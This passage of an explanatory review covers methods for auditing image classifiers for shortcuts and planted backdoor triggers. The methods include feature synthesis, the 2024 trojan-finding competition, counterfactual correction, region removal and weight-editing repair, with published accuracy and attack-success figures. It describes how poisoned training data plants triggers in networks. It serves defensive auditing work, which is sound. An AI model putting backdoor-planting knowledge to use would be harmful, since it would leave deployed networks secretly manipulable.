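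The team tested whether the marked places matter by weakening the network's inner signals in blocks linked to the shortcut and strengthening them in blocks linked to the task. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, with a shuffled map for comparison.

| Data and network | Unchanged | OSCAR's map | Shuffled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, Inception V3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
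| Radiographs, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Radiographs, Inception V3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

This is good evidence that OSCAR marked useful locations on faces. The correction hardly helped for radiographs, perhaps because fluid around the lungs has no fixed position and the cues for sex are spread out.

### What an auditor must already know

OSCAR requires an attribute label for every image, enough exceptions to build a balanced training set, and roughly aligned pictures. Someone with those labels can also calculate accuracy for each group directly. The face network's 21% accuracy on one group already shows a serious problem. OSCAR mainly adds a suggestion of where the cause lies.

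OSCAR can still help find an unknown visual cue. For example, an engineer may have a record of which hospital each radiograph came from without knowing that the hospitals use different tags. If she suspects the hospital matters, she could use it as the attribute, and the block containing the tag might then stand out. OSCAR can't help her find a backdoor this way if she has neither triggered images nor any record linked to the trigger.

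### Several patterns for one attribute

A single profile for a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places across images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the contributions for each image separately. They make two maps per image, one of the blocks linked to the attribute and one of the blocks linked to the task. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, to describe each pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns.

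The team used bird photographs, microscope images of tissue and skin photographs, as well as the faces and chest radiographs. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. For the tissue and skin images, the attribute was the source, such as the medical centre.

The network often failed on images that matched certain patterns. In one group of faces, it misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, and most of the ten showed blond men. The team displayed only the two of eight patterns with the highest error rates, so this example is partly a result of selection. In a fairer test, the team learned the patterns and their error rates from half the test images and ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors.

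Covering parts of the images gave mixed evidence on whether the method can locate the shortcut. The team measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, which should shrink if a mask removes the shortcut. Covering the blocks that the patterns linked to the attribute reduced this gap in only three of ten combinations of dataset and network, and in one of those three, random masks reduced it by about as much. Covering the task blocks usually did far more damage, so the method may be better at finding what the network needs than what it should ignore.

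Changing signals inside the network worked better. The table shows the vision transformer's accuracy gap, in percentage points, before and after five rounds of correction. The last column shows the gap for the baseline network.

| Data | Before | After five rounds | Baseline network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Chest radiographs | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| Birds | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Tissue | 32 | 25 | 11 |
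| Skin | 38 | 32 | 14 |

The baseline had the smallest gap every time, and this method requires training it anyway, so it is the obvious choice if the aim is a fairer network. The patterns are more useful for understanding why an existing network fails. The correction also strengthened task signals, so the improvement is not proof that the correction removed the shortcut. On tissue and skin images, weakening only the shortcut signals did not reliably help.

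Each analysis covers one known attribute, although the paper's title includes the phrase "multiple shortcut groups". Achara and colleagues suggest using other tools to propose attributes, then testing them one at a time.

### Rare, moving and shapeless cues

Averaging works best when a cue is common and stays in one place. Suppose a tag appears in the same corner of 5% of radiographs. Even if that corner becomes the most important block in every tagged image, its median rank across the whole set moves only from the 50th to the 47th percentile of its earlier ranks. SpRAy or the per-image version of OSCAR might still isolate the tagged images, although the 2026 tests of OSCAR used attributes present in half the test set.

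A moving cue is harder for the original OSCAR to detect. If a tag can appear anywhere on a 16 by 16 grid, each block contains it in only one image in 256, and the median hardly changes. Aligning the images would not help, because the tag moves independently of the anatomy.

Some cues occupy a specific part of the image but don't produce a distinctive map. If one network relies on a follicle's size and another on its cells, both may highlight the whole follicle. The baseline would then explain nearly all the agreement between the tested and attribute networks, leaving OSCAR little to detect. Scores from inner layers, which SpRAy can use, might distinguish the two cues.

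Repeated errors in the maps are a bigger problem for SpRAy than for OSCAR. In the experiments with cats and dogs, maps highlighted a watermark even when the network had no reason to use it. SpRAy could easily group the watermarked pictures together and suggest a shortcut that does not exist. The maps from OSCAR's baseline network would highlight the watermark too, so the comparison would remove much of the shared error. Averaging over many pictures could then bring out the small difference between networks trained with and without the shortcut. But to train that baseline, someone must already know about the watermark or have a record of something that goes with it.

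## Tests that do not rely on maps

An engineer who already suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can add it to other pictures and count how many predictions change, which is better evidence than any map. Finding a feature to test is harder. Researchers have developed several other methods for this, which differ mainly in what the user must already have. They have rarely tried these methods on accidental faults that nobody knew about beforehand.

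| Test | What the user needs | Faults in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a feature | A suspected feature | Planted and accidental, all suspected beforehand |
| Feature synthesis | The network and a class to examine | Planted triggers, and accidental faults for one method |
| Counterfactual images | Ordinary images, an image generator and someone who knows the subject | Planted and accidental, all known beforehand |
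| Removing regions | An affected image | Planted triggers |
| Maps of training images | A wrong prediction and the training data | Planted patches |
| Attribution-guided repair | An affected image and a cleaned copy | Planted faults and one accidental shortcut, all known beforehand |

### Adding and removing a feature

Let $x_i$ be an image without the suspected feature and $x_i^+$ the same image with it. The feature's average effect on the probability of class $c$ is

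$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_c(x_i^+)-p_c(x_i)\big]$$

If a feature is pasted into an image and nothing else changes, any change in the network's output must come from the feature or from the editing. Pasting a plain patch of the same size in the same place shows how much comes from the editing. If a hospital tag raises the predicted probability of arthritis by 0.40 on average and a grey rectangle raises it by 0.05, the network is responding to something about the tag itself.

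The test takes only two or three runs of the network per image. If none of 100 predictions change, the tester can be 95% confident that the feature changes fewer than about 3% of predictions on similar images.

Adding a feature to test images and removing it can give different results. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained small networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars. They varied the share of dog pictures in the training set that had a coloured square in the corner, from none to all. As the share rose, the networks soon began to mistake ships with the square for dogs, but they still recognised dogs without it until nearly every training dog had one. Removing the square leaves the dog visible, so it only tests whether the network needs the shortcut, whereas adding the square to a ship tests whether the shortcut can override everything else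 in the picture.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, made a similar comparison for an accidental shortcut, the coloured patches in ISIC skin photographs. Their network correctly classified 87.5% of the images with patches and 61.5% of those without. If the two sets show different lesions, other differences could explain part of this gap. Editing the patch out of each photograph and comparing the network's results before and after would avoid that problem.

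The direct test can also miss a feature that works only in combination with another. In the network that Casper and colleagues built for their 2023 study, adding a green star to images of wallets made the network label them "orangutan" 98% of the time, but the training data also included correctly labeled images of other objects with the star. A tester who added the star to 100 random ImageNet photographs would have less than a 10% chance of including a wallet. The tester therefore has to count the changes separately for each class. Some features, such as the noise of a particular scanner, are also hard to edit cleanly.

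### Building images from the network alone

Feature synthesis needs no image that contains the trigger. The user chooses a class $t$, and the software starts with a patch $\delta$ of random colours. It then adjusts the patch repeatedly to make the network choose that class. A typical version looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_t\big(x_i \text{ with } \delta \text{ pasted in}\big)-\lambda R(\delta)$$

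where $R$ penalises jagged patterns that people can't interpret and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the network has learned to associate a smiley face with "bullfrog", the patch may come to resemble a smiley face. It may also come to resemble a frog, or a pattern that means nothing to a person.

Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on their 12 planted triggers. Four were patches, four were everyday objects, and four were styles, which redraw the whole picture in a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain. For each trigger, each method produced 100 images, and the team kept the ten that scored best. They showed these to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

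The table averages the published results for six of the methods. "Robust adversaries" adjust the internal activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which makes the patches look more like real objects. SNAFUE searches for real photographs that affect the network in the same way as a synthetic patch. TABOR refines Neural Cleanse.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
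|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust adversaries, one patch at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Robust adversaries, trained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Image that maximises the class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No method reached 50% on average. People did best on the everyday objects, although the network had learned those triggers least strongly. Results for individual triggers varied widely. With images from the trained generator, everyone identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork, while 98% identified the fork with the closely related method in the first row. An engineer would therefore do better to use several methods than to rely on the one with the best average.

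Every method failed on the style triggers overall. TABOR did best, perhaps because the team had adapted it to alter the whole picture. People who saw the images from all nine methods chose the right style only 8% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so the images may have led them to wrong options.

Feature synthesis still has a clear advantage over maps. When the same team tested 16 map methods, they had to supply images that already contained the trigger, and most of the methods performed poorly even then.

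Real debugging would be harder than this benchmark, in which participants chose from eight options and the researchers had told the software which class to examine. An engineer with a 1,000-class network would have to produce images for every class and notice that something in one set did not belong. Casper and colleagues tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, but it did worse.

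### The 2024 competition

The same group then ran a public competition on this network. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the score to beat as 49%, which the nine methods had achieved together. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entry by Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the trained generator.

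The organisers also hid four more triggers in the network and asked entrants to identify them by any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Two entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. These results are better evidence than the survey, because the entrants had no list of eight options to choose from.

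Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with an untampered one. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. The other entry, Nicolson's TextCAVs, was a form of concept activation that synthesised no images and derived each concept's direction from a word instead of example images. A language model supplied the words, and Nicolson ranked them by how much more the backdoored network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did. A comparison network is easy to find for ImageNet, but the engineer with the knee classifier might not have one.

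Tagade and Rumbelow, who identified three of the triggers, also found that simply maximising the class score tended to produce images that showed the strong, legitimate features of the class and hid the trigger. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, but this did not eliminate the problem. They expect it to make their method hard to use on a large scale.

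Style triggers remained a problem after the competition. Casper and colleagues conclude that at least some methods can now help people find every patch and object trigger in the benchmark, but that style triggers may be too hard to synthesise, too hard for people to recognise, or both.

Other model-only tests try to decide whether a network has a backdoor. *DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator to reconstruct a possible trigger for each pair of source and target classes, then labels the network "trojaned" or "clean". A network with ten classes has 90 such pairs and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000, so the user may have to narrow the search first. In the auditing games of *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), methods based on adversarial attacks were right every time, but only with hints.

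### Looking for faults that nobody planted

SNAFUE is the only method here whose developers used it to search for unknown, accidental faults. Casper and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet ResNet-18 without planted triggers. For each attack, they synthesised ten patches that pushed the network towards classifying images of one class as another. They then searched 265,457 small natural images for those that produced signals similar to the patches' near the end of the network, leaving out any that the network already associated with the target class. Finally, they tested the 300 closest matches directly by pasting them into real photographs, and kept the ten that worked best.

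Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could change the network's prediction to "carton", and adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could change it to "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to bias in the training data. Other findings were harder to explain this way, such as black-and-white birds that pushed predictions towards "killer whale".

The 5,000 attacks paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% made the network assign at least half of the images to the target class. Patches cut from pictures of the target class did so 10.4% of the time, so unrelated objects were not much less effective.

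SNAFUE did much worse on classes that don't resemble each other. When the team tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images. The method also can't find a fault that no pasted object would trigger, such as reliance on blur or on an object's size. A person still has to decide which of the thousands of effects are faults.

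### Asking what would change the answer

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of a real image that the network assigns to a different class. If the changes are small and realistic, they suggest what the network relies on. Counterfactual images can reveal properties that have no location of their own, such as the follicle's size, which changed in the altered ovary images.

Bender and colleagues use such images to correct the network. Their method is CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation), which Delzer and Bender later compared with other corrections. Its steps are:

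1. An image generator alters each training image until the network changes its answer.
2. A "teacher" compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has, the altered image joins the training data with the new label. If not, it joins with the original label.
4. The network trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats.

Suppose the generator only shrinks a growing follicle, and the network changes its label from "growing" to "primordial". The teacher sees that the layers of cells are the same and keeps the label "growing". The training data now contain another small growing follicle, which makes size a worse predictor of the label. The teacher has to know about follicles but doesn't have to suspect beforehand that the network relies on size.

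The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, with equal weight for each. Unlike CFKD, the competing methods received correct labels showing which images contained the shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Before correction | Best competing method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
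| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type; follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The researchers set the strength of the correlation themselves in four of the five datasets. They left only the follicle shortcut as it arose, and they knew about it before the test. CFKD also improved networks when the data contained no deliberate correlation, which Bender and colleagues take as a sign that it had corrected unknown shortcuts. The improvement may also have come from the teacher's additional training data, since the teacher was usually a second network, as in the comparison by Delzer and Bender. A human acted as teacher only in a test with the artificial squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network to guessing, so the quality of the answers matters.

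The results also depend heavily on the image generator. Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with three older ones, and on the tissue images two of them reduced accuracy and the third did not improve it. If the generator can't produce a change, the teacher will never see it. A generator that has learned only from clean images would probably not draw an artificial trigger, but the study did not test backdoors. Checking image pairs by hand also quickly becomes impractical when there are thousands of them.

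### Removing regions from a suspicious image

Someone who has an image with a trigger can look for the part that controls the prediction. *Beyond Small Patches* automates this search with a method called TRIM, which needs only the network's predictions. TRIM resembles occlusion, but it fills each region with plausible content instead of grey and checks only whether the predicted class changes.

TRIM uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions. It skips any that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these probably show the main object or the background. It then replaces the remaining regions one at a time, and marks a region as suspicious if replacing it changes the prediction. Finally, it replaces all the marked regions together and classifies the repaired image.

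The researchers tested TRIM on networks with small planted triggers. The table averages five kinds of attack on each dataset.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, TRIM | ImageNet-10, before | ImageNet-10, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 97.9% | 3.8% | 78.5% | 5.1% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.9% | 85.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

The main weakness of this approach is that TRIM can't distinguish a trigger from a small but legitimate feature, since removing part of a real object can also change a prediction. The drop of five or six points in clean accuracy reflects this.

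TRIM can also miss a trigger when the image contains two and either would be enough, because removing one leaves the prediction unchanged. In practice, it still reduced the success rate of a two-trigger attack from 91.6% to 3.5%. It did worse against triggers tailored to each image, where 16.3% of attacks succeeded. The size limit should prevent it from detecting anything that alters the whole picture, such as a style or a change in brightness. Raising the limit did not help in the researchers' own tests, because TRIM then removed more of the ordinary content.

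The evidence for TRIM comes only from planted triggers, in networks trained with a large share of poisoned images, usually 10%. It is unclear whether TRIM would do as well against a backdoor planted with far fewer images, as in Casper and colleagues' network.

The running time depends on how the software fills the gaps. Simple interpolation takes about 0.02 seconds per replacement, while the more realistic generator takes about 5.9 seconds. With the generator, checking the roughly 50 regions in an ImageNet-10 picture would take about five minutes, although *Beyond Small Patches* elsewhere gives a total of about seven seconds. TRIM also stores its results for regions it has already checked. After 1,000 pictures, it had to replace only 28% of the candidate regions on ImageNet-10.

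### Tracing an error back to the training images

A network that relies on a shortcut can make errors when the shortcut is missing. Bacha and George trained a network on pictures of sheep with a red square in the corner and pictures of cows without one. The network often classified a sheep without the square as a cow. The Grad-CAM map of one such picture highlighted the sheep, and no map could have highlighted the missing square.

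Their method, training feature attribution, draws the map on a training image instead. It first finds the training images with the most influence on the prediction. If $g(z)$ is the direction in which the network's weights would have to change to alter the error on image $z$, the influence score is

$$s(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(g(z_{\text{train}}),\, g(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

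A score near 1 means that learning from the training image reduces the error on the test image, and a score near −1 means that it increases the error. The method then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and the resulting map highlighted the square.

To test whether the highlighted pixels mattered, Bacha and George kept only the top 10% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. Keeping the top pixels continued to reduce the error more than keeping random ones for shares of up to 60%.

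In the experiment with dogs and ships, the maps also concentrated more on the coloured square as the networks relied on it more. But the researchers did not include a square that was equally common in every class, so they did not show whether the maps would also highlight a conspicuous mark that the network ignores, as ordinary gradient maps often do.

The method works only for someone who has the training data and has noticed a wrong prediction. It also has to compare the test image with every candidate training image, and it needs dozens of noisy copies of an image to produce clear maps. The published tests used planted patches, apart from a few ordinary errors, such as a sheep that the network mistook for a dog. If an engineer found a tag this way, she could confirm that the network relies on it by adding the tag to other images.

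### Repairing a fault once someone has found it

The repair method of Yang and colleagues starts with a known trigger or shortcut, which is what most of these tests try to find. The user supplies an image that contains it and a cleaned copy of the same image. For the skin photographs, the team made the copies by hand, covering each coloured patch with skin from another region.

The method uses integrated gradients to decide which layer to change, with the affected image as the baseline and the cleaned copy as the endpoint. In each layer, the scores add up to the same total change in the output, which makes the layers comparable. The method picks the layer where an edit should have the largest effect and changes its weights $W$ to

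$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

Here $k^*$ is the layer's input for the affected image, and $\Lambda$ is chosen so that the layer's output matches its output for the cleaned copy. The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's usual inputs and helps limit the edit's effect on other images. The method measures the network's accuracy after each edit and may edit a different layer next.

With a single pair of images, this reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 1.3%, while overall accuracy stayed at 93.7%. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 87.2% to 1.6% and accuracy from 69.1% to 66.8%. Ordinary retraining with 20 cleaned images still left success rates of 13.2% and 21.9%. A repair based on a trigger in one corner also worked when the trigger was elsewhere, leaving success rates of 9% to 10%.

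For the skin photographs, the team used ten pairs. Accuracy on images with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, almost the same as the 61.0% on images without them. The network had lost the advantage the patches gave it but had not become better at recognising lesions. These figures also do not rule out a more dangerous error. In the experiment by Hesse and colleagues, a network that seemed largely repaired still classified most malignant lesions as benign when a patch was beside them. Anyone who repairs such a network should therefore add patches to images of malignant lesions and count the errors.
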